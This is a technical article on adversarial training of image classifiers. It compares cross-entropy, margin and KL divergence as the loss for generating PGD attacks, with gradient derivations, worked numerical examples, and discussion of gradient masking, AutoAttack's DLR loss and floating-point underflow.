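# Cross-entropy, margin and KL losses for generating the attacks in adversarial training

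## Adversarial training and the two places where a loss is chosen

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, more robust to inputs altered to fool it. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image to make the network misclassify it, and the network then learns from the changed images and their correct labels. A loss function, which measures how badly the network does on an input, is used in two places. The attack changes the image to raise the inner loss, and the training step changes the network's weights to lower the outer loss. Most implementations use the same function for both, but the two can differ. Researchers have mainly tried three inner losses: cross-entropy, the logit margin and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

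### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 budget

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a standard photograph classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference no viewer could see.

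Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a distance and a limit on it. Adversarial training usually uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 that software rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attack move every one of those numbers up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3 percent of the range. The allowed perturbations fill a box around the image, 16 levels wide along each dimension. No distance of this kind matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which one comes closest.

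A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and its answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and serve as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, so it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one. The margin loss skips the softmax and subtracts the true-class logit from the highest wrong-class logit, which gives 1 − 2 = −1 here. It is positive when the network misclassifies the input. The KL loss measures how far the probabilities on the perturbed input have moved from those on the clean input, and it uses no label.

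### The min-max objective and its smooth stand-ins

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, a form that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

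Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $(x,y)$ for an image and its label drawn from the data, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the box of allowed perturbations. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss when the weights are fixed. The minimum outside is the learner's problem, which is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

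Ideally $L$ would be the classification error itself, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the whole expression would equal the share of inputs that a perfect attacker could make the model misclassify. Gradient methods cannot use this error because it is a step function. A small change to a pixel almost never changes which logit is highest, so the error stays the same and its gradient is zero. Where the answer flips, the error jumps and has no gradient. The same problem arises with small changes to the weights, so both the attacker and the learner need a smooth function in place of the error.

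Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that replacing classification error with cross-entropy is justified for the learner but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. When the model answers wrongly, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss in base 2 is at least 1. A learner who minimizes the average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the error rate. An attacker who maximizes the same loss only raises that bound, and the model may still classify the image correctly. They conclude that the attacker should maximize the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the true class, while the learner keeps cross-entropy.

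### One attack and one weight update

Finding the exact maximum in the brackets is NP-hard, so training relies on an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the inner loss. It starts from a random point $\delta^{(0)}$ in the box and repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{inner}}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

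where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so each of the 3,072 numbers moves by the full step unless its gradient is exactly zero. The projection then clips any number that has left the box back to its edge, and in practice also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. With the KL loss, the prediction on the clean image takes the place of the label $y$.

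In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used ten steps of 2/255. These total 20/255, more than the width of the box, so the attack can reach any corner from any start. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of the same size, which total just under the width. According to Gowal and colleagues, training with fewer than seven steps often yields networks whose gradients mislead attacks, and using more than ten brought no significant gain.

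One iteration of training then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images (128 in the basic CIFAR-10 runs of Gowal and colleagues).
2. Hold the weights fixed and pick a random starting perturbation for each image.
3. Run the PGD steps on the inner loss, and call the result $\hat\delta$.
4. Compute the outer loss on the perturbed images $x+\hat\delta$. In standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) this is cross-entropy with the true labels; some methods, such as TRADES, add a term for the clean images.
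5. Differentiate the outer loss with respect to the weights, treating $\hat\delta$ as a constant, and move the weights one step downhill.

With ten attack steps, each batch requires eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The inner loss appears only in step 3 and the outer loss only in steps 4 and 5, so a programmer can change either without changing the other. The general algorithm in *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), accordingly has separate slots for the attack loss and the training loss.

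Step 5 treats $\hat\delta$ as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if $\hat\delta$ maximises a loss, the gradient of that maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at $\hat\delta$ with $\hat\delta$ held fixed. They concede that the theorem's conditions fail for real networks, which are not differentiable everywhere, and for PGD, which finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the shortcut works anyway, they report that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. The theorem also assumes that the attack and the learner use the same loss. When the attack maximises the margin or KL loss and the learner minimises cross-entropy, $\hat\delta$ is no longer chosen to maximise the outer loss, and only experimental results support the shortcut.

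### How cross-entropy became the default

The first attacks already used cross-entropy. Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers, searched for a small perturbation by minimising its size plus a loss term, for which cross-entropy was a common choice. Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient to increase the training loss.

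Carlini and Wagner compared the default, cross-entropy, with six other objectives for attacking ordinarily trained networks. They gave each objective 10,000 optimiser steps per attempt and searched for the best constant to weigh it against the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a difference of logits worked best. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, this objective needed an average perturbation of Euclidean length 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy, and both succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but their table is less clear, since three objectives built from softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44 to 55 percent of the same cases.

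The difficulty that Carlini and Wagner diagnosed mostly disappears in adversarial training. They found that the gradient of cross-entropy averaged about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so no single constant could balance loss against distance along the whole path. PGD with a fixed budget has no such constant, and it uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the gradient's size does not matter unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

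A year later, Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy both to generate the attacks and to train the network. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of clean test images correctly and 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack. Under a 30-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, accuracy was 46.8 percent, so that attack was no stronger on this network. This training method, called PGD-AT, is the baseline for most later comparisons.

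### Measuring robustness without being fooled

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure means little unless the attack is specified. The same network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1 percent against the one-step method, 50.0 percent against seven PGD steps and 45.8 percent against twenty. Each of these numbers is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because an adversarial example may exist even when the attack fails to find one.

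Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that different papers could report against the same strong test. It combines four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that begins with a large step and halves it when progress stalls.
- APGD on a "difference of logits ratio", a margin divided by a gap between other logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant changes nothing. It runs once towards each of nine wrong classes.
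- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that sees only the model's output scores and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran this test on 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than its original paper reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower.

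Much of that gap comes from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead gradient-based attacks, making the model look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons a defence seems to work and later breaks. Masking can arise when the softmax saturates, giving the true class a probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. It can also arise when the loss surface is so jagged that the local slope does not indicate where the nearest adversarial example lies.

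Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. They judged that PGD-AT itself does not cause masking.

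Some variants of adversarial training appear at least somewhat more robust under PGD than under stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, which changes the outer loss to treat misclassified examples differently, and measured 71.08 percent robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Under their stronger suite of attacks, the network's robust accuracy was 60.63 percent.

Gradient masking varies between models, so a weak attack overestimates the robustness of some far more than others and can reverse their ranking. In Croce and Hein's table, a defence by Zhang and Xu had a published robust accuracy of 68.7 percent, compared with 47.04 percent for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the figures fell to 36.45 and 44.04 percent, which reversed the order. Comparisons of inner losses are especially vulnerable to this problem because a network may learn to mask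 its gradients against the loss used to attack it in training. Gowal and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained on margin attacks, and a 40-step margin attack at test time did not reveal it.

Comparisons between methods can also mislead if they ignore when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust test error, the complement of robust accuracy, under a ten-step PGD attack. This error fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4 percent by the end of training while the loss on adversarial training images kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from the choice of checkpoint. TRADES had reported 43.4 percent from an early checkpoint, and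 PGD-AT matched it once Rice and colleagues stopped it early too. Gowal and colleagues later stopped both methods early, tested them with stronger attacks, and found TRADES ahead by about one percentage point. They choose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images and warn that the attack used for that choice must also be strong.

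## How cross-entropy, margin and KL losses steer the attack

PGD uses only the signs of the inner loss's gradient, so the three losses can be compared by their gradients. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, and only the weights differ between losses.

Below, $x' = x+\delta$ is the perturbed image, $z_i$ and $p_i$ are the network's logits and softmax probabilities for $x'$, $y$ is the true class, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to $x'$.

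### The three gradients

Cross-entropy written in terms of the logits is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, so the gradient is $\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y$. Because the probabilities sum to one, $1-p_y$ equals the total probability of the wrong classes, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla(z_i - z_y).$$

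The difference $z_i - z_y$ is the lead of wrong class $i$ over the true class, which is negative while the true class is ahead. Cross-entropy pushes up all these leads at once, weighting each by the probability of its class. The weights sum to $1-p_y$, so the gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the leads, multiplied by $1-p_y$. This factor is positive and doesn't change the gradient's signs, so in exact arithmetic a PGD step depends only on the weighted average.

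*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten logits. The true class has a logit of 3.8, and the three highest wrong classes have 3.6, 2.5 and 1.7. Those three get 62, 21 and 9 percent of the weight in the average, and the other six wrong classes share the remaining 8 percent. So more than a third of the push goes to classes other than the one closest to overtaking the true class.

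The margin loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y, \qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{margin}} = \nabla(z_r - z_y),$$

where $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit at the current point. All the weight goes to that one rival. If another wrong class overtakes it between two steps, the direction of the attack changes abruptly. Robey and colleagues avoid these jumps by running a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result with the largest lead.

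The KL loss compares the probabilities on the clean image, $p_i(x)$, with those on the perturbed one:

$$\ell_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x')}.$$

The attack does not change the clean probabilities, so they act as constants. Expanding $\log p_i(x')$ as before gives

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big)\,\nabla z_i.$$

The gradient of the KL loss is the gradient of cross-entropy with the clean prediction in place of the label. If the network gives the true class a probability close to 1 on the clean image, the two losses are nearly the same. Otherwise, their gradients can point in different directions.

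The table lists the weight that each loss puts on each logit gradient. A step along the loss gradient tends to raise logits with positive weights and lower those with negative ones.

| Inner loss | Weight on the true class | Weight on a wrong class $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-(1-p_y)$ | $p_i$ |
| Margin | $-1$ | 1 for the strongest rival, 0 for the rest |
| KL | $p_y(x') - p_y(x)$ | $p_i(x') - p_i(x)$ |

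Cross-entropy and the margin always push the true class's score down. With KL, the direction depends on where the perturbed image already is. On the clean image the two predictions are identical, so the KL gradient is zero, and an attack that steps along the gradient's sign would never move from there. A KL attack therefore needs a random start, whereas cross-entropy and the margin have a usable gradient on the clean image.

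### Two classes

With two classes there is a single wrong class and a single lead, which is the margin $M$. Dividing through by $e^{z_y}$ inside the logarithm turns cross-entropy into

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = \log\big(1+e^{M}\big).$$

This function rises whenever $M$ rises, so any perturbation that maximises one loss also maximises the other. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use the same case in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, where logits $(t, 0)$ with the first class true give a cross-entropy of $\log(1+e^{-t})$ and a margin of $-t$.

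The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin times the probability of the wrong class, which is positive, so the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel. PGD attacks that use the two losses and start from the same point therefore follow the same path to the same end point, provided that the computer does the arithmetic exactly.

With two classes, cross-entropy goes up exactly when the margin does, so the objective cannot be to blame when cross-entropy fails. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes such a failure in an attack on two-class image classifiers. The attack used APGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. Even after extensive tuning, it did not bring accuracy down to zero on one network, CaiT-C. The paper then switched to a loss that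 equals the margin for two classes. APGD sets its step size by checking whether the loss went up, so in exact arithmetic the switch would have changed nothing. The most likely cause is numerical.

### Three or more classes

With a third class, cross-entropy and the margin can rank two perturbed images in opposite orders. Suppose that the first class is true and that an attack can reach either of these points:

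| Logits | Probabilities | Answer | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | right | 1.03 | −0.1 |
| (2, 2.1, −3) | 0.47, 0.52, 0.003 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.1 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy ends at the top row, where the network still answers correctly, while one that maximises the margin loss ends at the bottom row, where the network is wrong. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which is lower in the top row. There, two wrong classes split 0.64 between them, so neither beats the true class's 0.36. In the bottom row the wrong classes have only 0.53 in total, but nearly all of it belongs to one class, which beats the true class's 0.47.

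How far this disagreement can go follows from writing cross-entropy in terms of all the leads:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

If the network answers correctly, every lead is negative and each of the $K-1$ exponentials is below 1, so the loss is below $\log K$. If it answers wrongly, the loss is at least $\log 2$, and this bound justifies the learner's use of cross-entropy. A cross-entropy below $\log 2$ (a true-class probability above $1/2$) therefore guarantees a correct answer, and one above $\log K$ (a probability below $1/K$) guarantees an error. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong.

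For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30. With 100 classes it extends to 4.61, and with two it shrinks to a single value, as the equivalence above requires. Robey and colleagues give an extreme example of this construction with two points. At the first, the classifier gives the true class a probability just above $1/K$ and every other class about the same, so the prediction is correct but the loss grows without bound as classes are added. At the second, it gives one wrong class just over one half and the true class just under, so the prediction is wrong but the loss stays near 0.69. They also give a linear three-class classifier for which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the prediction correct, although an adversarial example exists within the budget.

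The same formula limits how large a difference in margin cross-entropy can get backwards. For a given margin $M$, cross-entropy is smallest when the strongest rival is the only one that counts and largest when all the wrong classes are level with it:

$$\log\big(1+e^{M}\big) \;\le\; \ell_{\text{CE}} \;\le\; \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{M}\big).$$

If one point's margin exceeds another's by more than $\log(K-1)$, its cross-entropy must be higher too. For ten classes that threshold is 2.20, and robust networks often have logits small enough for a difference of that size to matter. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) found that the gap between the two highest logits on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 10 for a network trained with TRADES, and stayed below about 1 for a network trained with another defence, hypersphere embedding.

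The sign of the margin shows whether each image is misclassified, which is all an attack on a fixed network needs. The average margin over many images, however, can rank classifiers wrongly. If one classifier has worst-case margins of −0.1 on each of two images and another has −5 and +1, the first makes no errors and averages −0.1, while the second is wrong on half the images and averages −2. A learner minimising the average margin would choose the second. Le and colleagues prove a general version for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the margin and the DLR loss. Under any of these losses, a classifier whose robust error is close to 100 percent can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust error. This result is a reason for caution about the outer loss, but it does not weaken the argument for using the margin as the inner loss.

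### The direction of a KL attack

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on the clean image. A perturbation that raises this to 0.99 gives a KL loss of 1.18, while one that lowers it to 0.4, making the network predict the wrong class, gives only 0.08. The probability would have to fall to about 0.05 to match the loss of 1.18. If the allowed perturbations can only move the probability between 0.4 and 0.99, an attack that maximises KL makes the network more certain of the right answer.

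The gradient shows how PGD gets there. With two classes and $o$ as the wrong one, it simplifies to

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{KL}} = \big(p_y(x')-p_y(x)\big)\,\nabla(z_y - z_o).$$

The attack keeps moving the true-class probability in whichever direction the random start moved it. If the start happens to raise the probability, the bracket is positive and the next step raises it further.

If a two-class network's logit gap $z_y - z_o$ changes linearly with the pixels, the start is uniform over the box, and clipping to valid pixel values is ignored, then by symmetry half of all starts raise the gap. From each of these, the KL attack runs to the corner of the box where the network is most confident in the correct answer. Real networks are not linear and usually have more than two classes, so the share will differ, but nothing in the KL loss itself prevents such runs.

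Other features of the loss favour harmful perturbations. For any image that a two-class network classifies correctly, a change in the logit gap towards the error gives a larger KL than an equal change in the opposite direction. In the example, raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.99 takes a change of 4.19 in the logit gap. The same change towards the error lowers the probability to 0.02 and raises the KL loss to 1.62. The harmless direction can give the larger KL only where the network's logits are much easier to push that way.

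High confidence on the clean image also helps steer the KL attack away from the true class. If that class starts at 0.95, a rise to 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.04, whereas a fall to 0.5 gives 0.49. The risk of moving towards the true class is greatest when the network is unsure about the clean image. If the network already misclassifies that image, then for equal changes in the gap, the KL loss is larger for moves towards the correct class. A cross-entropy or margin attack on the same image would push further into the error, because it uses the label.

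### Large logits and rounding

The size of the cross-entropy gradient affects PGD only when the gradient rounds to zero, which depends on the scale of the logits. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, start from the fact that multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the predicted class. But on a correctly classified image, a large multiplier drives cross-entropy and its gradient towards zero. Training can therefore reduce the outer loss by enlarging the weights, without moving the decision boundary further from the data.

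They demonstrated the effect with a small network trained on handwritten digits without adversarial examples. When they cut weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.01 to 0.0001, clean accuracy rose from 96.54 to 98.33 percent. The estimated average distance from a test image to the decision boundary fell from 1.31 to 0.79, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 48.41 to 4.69 percent.

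An attack that tries to raise cross-entropy on the true class has its weakest gradient at the start, when the network is confident and correct. In a targeted attack, which lowers the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong class, the gradient weakens as the attack succeeds. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that it tends to zero once the network is confident in the target class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) attributes the failure of targeted cross-entropy attacks to keep widening the target's lead to this saturation. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that taking the sign of the gradient does not help once the computer has rounded it to zero.

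Yu and Xu worked out when the computed cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The largest wrong-class term in the softmax is $e^{-\Delta}$, which becomes zero when it falls below the smallest positive number that the format can hold. This happens at a gap of about 16.64 in half precision (16 bits), 103.28 in single precision (32 bits) and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits). Above that gap, the computed probability of the true class is 1, the gradient is zero, and the attack returns the image it started from.

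Part of the gradient disappears earlier, because in single precision $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the logit gap reaches about 17. This removes the downward push on the true-class logit and leaves only a tiny upward push on the others.

For one published defence, the neural level sets network of Atzmon and colleagues, most of the gaps that Yu and Xu plotted are in the thousands, far beyond all of these thresholds. The network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.30 percent. PGD with 100 steps reduced this only to 79.12 percent when it used cross-entropy, but to 40.07 percent when it used the margin. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD on cross-entropy. Without division, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel and the attack had almost no effect. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, without changing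 any of the network's predictions.

Yu and Xu argue that rounding also weakens cross-entropy attacks on networks with ordinary logits. They rescaled the logits at every attack step to make the gap equal a fixed number $T$, treating the scaling factor as a constant when taking the gradient. They ran 100 steps against a TRADES network for many values of $T$. Above the underflow threshold, measured robust accuracy equalled clean accuracy. Below it, the attack was strongest near $T=1$ and weakened again as $T$ approached zero. The relative rounding error they calculated for two classes is also smallest near $T=1$. They therefore proposed the MIFPE loss, which is cross-entropy on logits rescaled to a gap of about 1. On the TRADES network it reduced measured robust accuracy from 55.21 to 53.22 percent, close to the 53.08 percent found by a much longer ensemble of attacks.

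The improvement is real, but rounding is a doubtful explanation for it. Yu and Xu repeated the experiment in half, single and double precision. Apart from the underflow thresholds, the results followed the same pattern, and ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy in all three formats. They concluded that extra precision is not worthwhile. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single precision, so if they were weakening the attack, double precision should have made it stronger. The errors also look too small to explain the improvement. At a gap of 10, the single-precision error in $1-p_y$ is roughly one part in a thousand, which is enough to flip the sign only of gradient components that are almost zero.

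Apart from its effect on rounding, rescaling changes how cross-entropy divides its weight among the rival classes when there are three or more classes. In the ten-logit example above, the top two logits are 0.2 apart, so rescaling to a gap of 1 multiplies every logit by five. The strongest rival's share of the weight then rises from 62 to 99.6 percent, and the loss behaves almost exactly like the margin loss. When the gap is 10, rescaling divides the logits by ten, which spreads the weight more evenly. MIFPE therefore averages broadly over the rivals when the network is confident and behaves much like a margin loss near the decision boundary.

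This would also explain another of their observations. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, the cross-entropy attack brought the true class's lead close to zero within a few steps, then stalled just short of an error. Yu and Xu attribute the stall to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. But the attack would be expected to stall there even in exact arithmetic, because cross-entropy can be higher when several classes are nearly tied than at an actual error.

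Pure margin attacks may not be the best alternative, however. Yu and Xu also varied the number of logits that could contribute to the gradient from three to all ten, and the attack on the TRADES network grew stronger as the number increased. They conclude that margin attacks are weaker because they discard the other classes. But the experiment switched logits off by scaling them until they underflowed, which also changed the weights on the remaining rivals, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

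Yu, Xu and colleagues later replaced the fixed $T=1$ with a value recomputed at each step to maximize the coefficient on the strongest rival's lead. With two classes the best value is about 1.28, the solution of $e^{T}(T-1)=1$, so the original 1 was already close and the gains were small. On the TRADES network, robust accuracy was 53.27 percent with either version.

### Rescaling the margin with the DLR loss

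The margin involves no exponentials and does not underflow when the logits are large. It does depend on their scale, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. Their difference of logits ratio, which AutoAttack uses, removes the dependence:

$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{margin}}}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the margin loss, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is between −1 and 0 when the answer is correct and positive when it is wrong. In the three-class example, DLR is −1, its lowest possible value, at the harmless point (0.1, 0, 0) and 0.02 at (2, 2.1, −3). It therefore ranks the two points as the margin does, whereas cross-entropy is higher at the harmless point.

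In PGD with sign steps, dividing the margin by a constant would change nothing. The denominator matters because it varies with the image and contributes a gradient of its own. For a correctly classified image, let $a$ be the gap between the true class and the second-highest class and $b$ the gap between the true class and the third. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{1}{b}\Big[\nabla z_{\pi_2} - \Big(1-\frac{a}{b}\Big)\nabla z_y - \frac{a}{b}\nabla z_{\pi_3}\Big].$$

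The attack raises the strongest rival and lowers both the true class and the third class. In the ten-logit example $a/b$ is 0.15, so the result is close to the plain margin. At (0.1, 0, 0) the ratio is 1, and the attack raises one rival and lowers the other without lowering the true class. Cross-entropy at that point raises both rivals equally, which tends to preserve the tie. Croce and Hein chose the denominator because it favours points where one rival has caught up with the true class and the third class lags behind.

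The formula needs at least three classes. With two, the numerator and denominator would contain the same gap, and the ratio would be constant, so the election study dropped the denominator and used the margin. Attacks aimed at a chosen class $t$ have a similar problem. If $z_t$ replaces the highest incorrect logit in the numerator and $t$ is the third-highest class, the ratio is exactly −1 and has a gradient of zero. Croce and Hein's targeted version therefore replaces $z_{\pi_3}$ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, which requires at least four classes.

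## The case for cross-entropy in both places

When testing a finished network, the goal is to find errors, and a margin or DLR attack can find some that a cross-entropy attack misses. During training, the attack also determines the input used to compute the weight gradient. The main argument for using cross-entropy for both the attack and the training loss concerns that gradient.

### One function to descend

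When the attack and the learner share a loss $L$, training has a single objective, the average worst-case loss $\rho(\theta)$ of the min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues stress that a small $\rho$ guarantees robustness to every attack within the budget, because the loss is then small at every point of the box. With cross-entropy, any image that an allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify has a worst-case loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so an average of 0.2 means that at most 29 percent of images are vulnerable. PGD can underestimate $\rho$, so in practice this bound is reliable only if the attack gets close to the worst-case loss.

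If the attack maximises the margin and the learner minimises cross-entropy, they no longer compete over one quantity, which is why Robey and colleagues call their version a non-zero-sum game. The learner then minimises the cross-entropy at the point with the highest margin, rather than at the point with the highest cross-entropy. This loss still bounds the error rate if the attack finds the true maximum of the margin, but it can jump as the model's weights change.

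Suppose an attack on a three-class network can reach the logits (0.1, 0, 0) and (2, 1.9, −3), with the first class true. Both points have a margin of −0.1, but their cross-entropies are 1.03 and 0.65. A tiny shift in the weights can change which point a margin attack picks, so the learner's cross-entropy can jump between the two values from one training step to the next. The worst-case cross-entropy stays near 1.03, because the maximum of a continuous loss over the box changes continuously with the weights.

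### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, which justifies holding the perturbation fixed during the weight update, has a short proof when the gradients exist. For a single image, let $g(\theta)=\max_\delta L(\theta,\delta)$, and let $\delta^*$ be a maximiser at the current weights $\theta_0$. The maximum is at least as high as the loss at any particular perturbation, so

$$g(\theta)\ge L(\theta,\delta^*)\ \text{ for every }\theta,\qquad g(\theta_0)=L(\theta_0,\delta^*).$$

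The difference $g(\theta)-L(\theta,\delta^*)$ is never negative and equals zero at $\theta_0$, so it has a minimum there. If both functions are differentiable at $\theta_0$, their gradients must be equal:

$$\nabla g(\theta_0)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,\delta^*).$$

The argument requires $L(\theta,\hat\delta)$ and $g(\theta)$ to be equal at $\theta_0$. If the attack finds $\hat\delta$ by maximising a different loss, $L(\theta_0,\hat\delta)$ can be strictly less than $g(\theta_0)$, and its gradient need not resemble that of $g$. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, currently 0, and two perturbations $a$ and $b$ have losses $1+\theta$ and $0.7-\theta$. The worst case is $a$, with a loss of 1. A step of 0.1 down the gradient at $a$ moves $\theta$ to −0.1 and reduces the worst-case loss to 0.9. A step of the same size down the gradient at $b$ moves $\theta$ to 0.1 and raises the worst-case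 loss to 1.1. A margin attack would return $b$ if the model misclassified the input under $b$ but not under $a$.

The chain rule gives another way to see the same loss of accuracy. When the weights change, the learner's loss changes both directly and because the attack's perturbation $\hat\delta$ moves. If $\hat\delta$ maximises the learner's own loss, its movement has no first-order effect on that loss, so the second contribution is zero. If $\hat\delta$ maximises the margin, the contribution is generally not zero, but standard training code omits it anyway. The exception is when $\hat\delta$ is at a corner of the box and stays there under small weight changes. The code then computes the correct gradient of the learner's loss at that corner, though this is still not the gradient of the worst-case loss.

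The bounds on cross-entropy in terms of the margin limit how far a margin attack can fall short. Let $M$ be the highest margin in the box. Cross-entropy at the margin's maximiser is at least $\log(1+e^M)$, and nowhere in the box does it exceed $\log(1+(K-1)e^M)$. The shortfall is therefore at most

$$\log\frac{1+(K-1)e^{M}}{1+e^{M}},$$

which is always below $\log(K-1)$. With ten classes, it is at most 0.67 when $M=-2$ and 1.61 when $M=0$. No such limit applies to a KL attack, which can end at a point where the true class has gained probability.

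### Approximate and multiple maximisers

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) requires a compact set of perturbations and a continuous loss that is differentiable and convex in the parameters for every perturbation. The box of allowed perturbations is compact, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Without stronger assumptions, the maximum may not have a gradient. According to *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), the theorem in general gives only directional derivatives, the rates of change along one chosen direction at a time.

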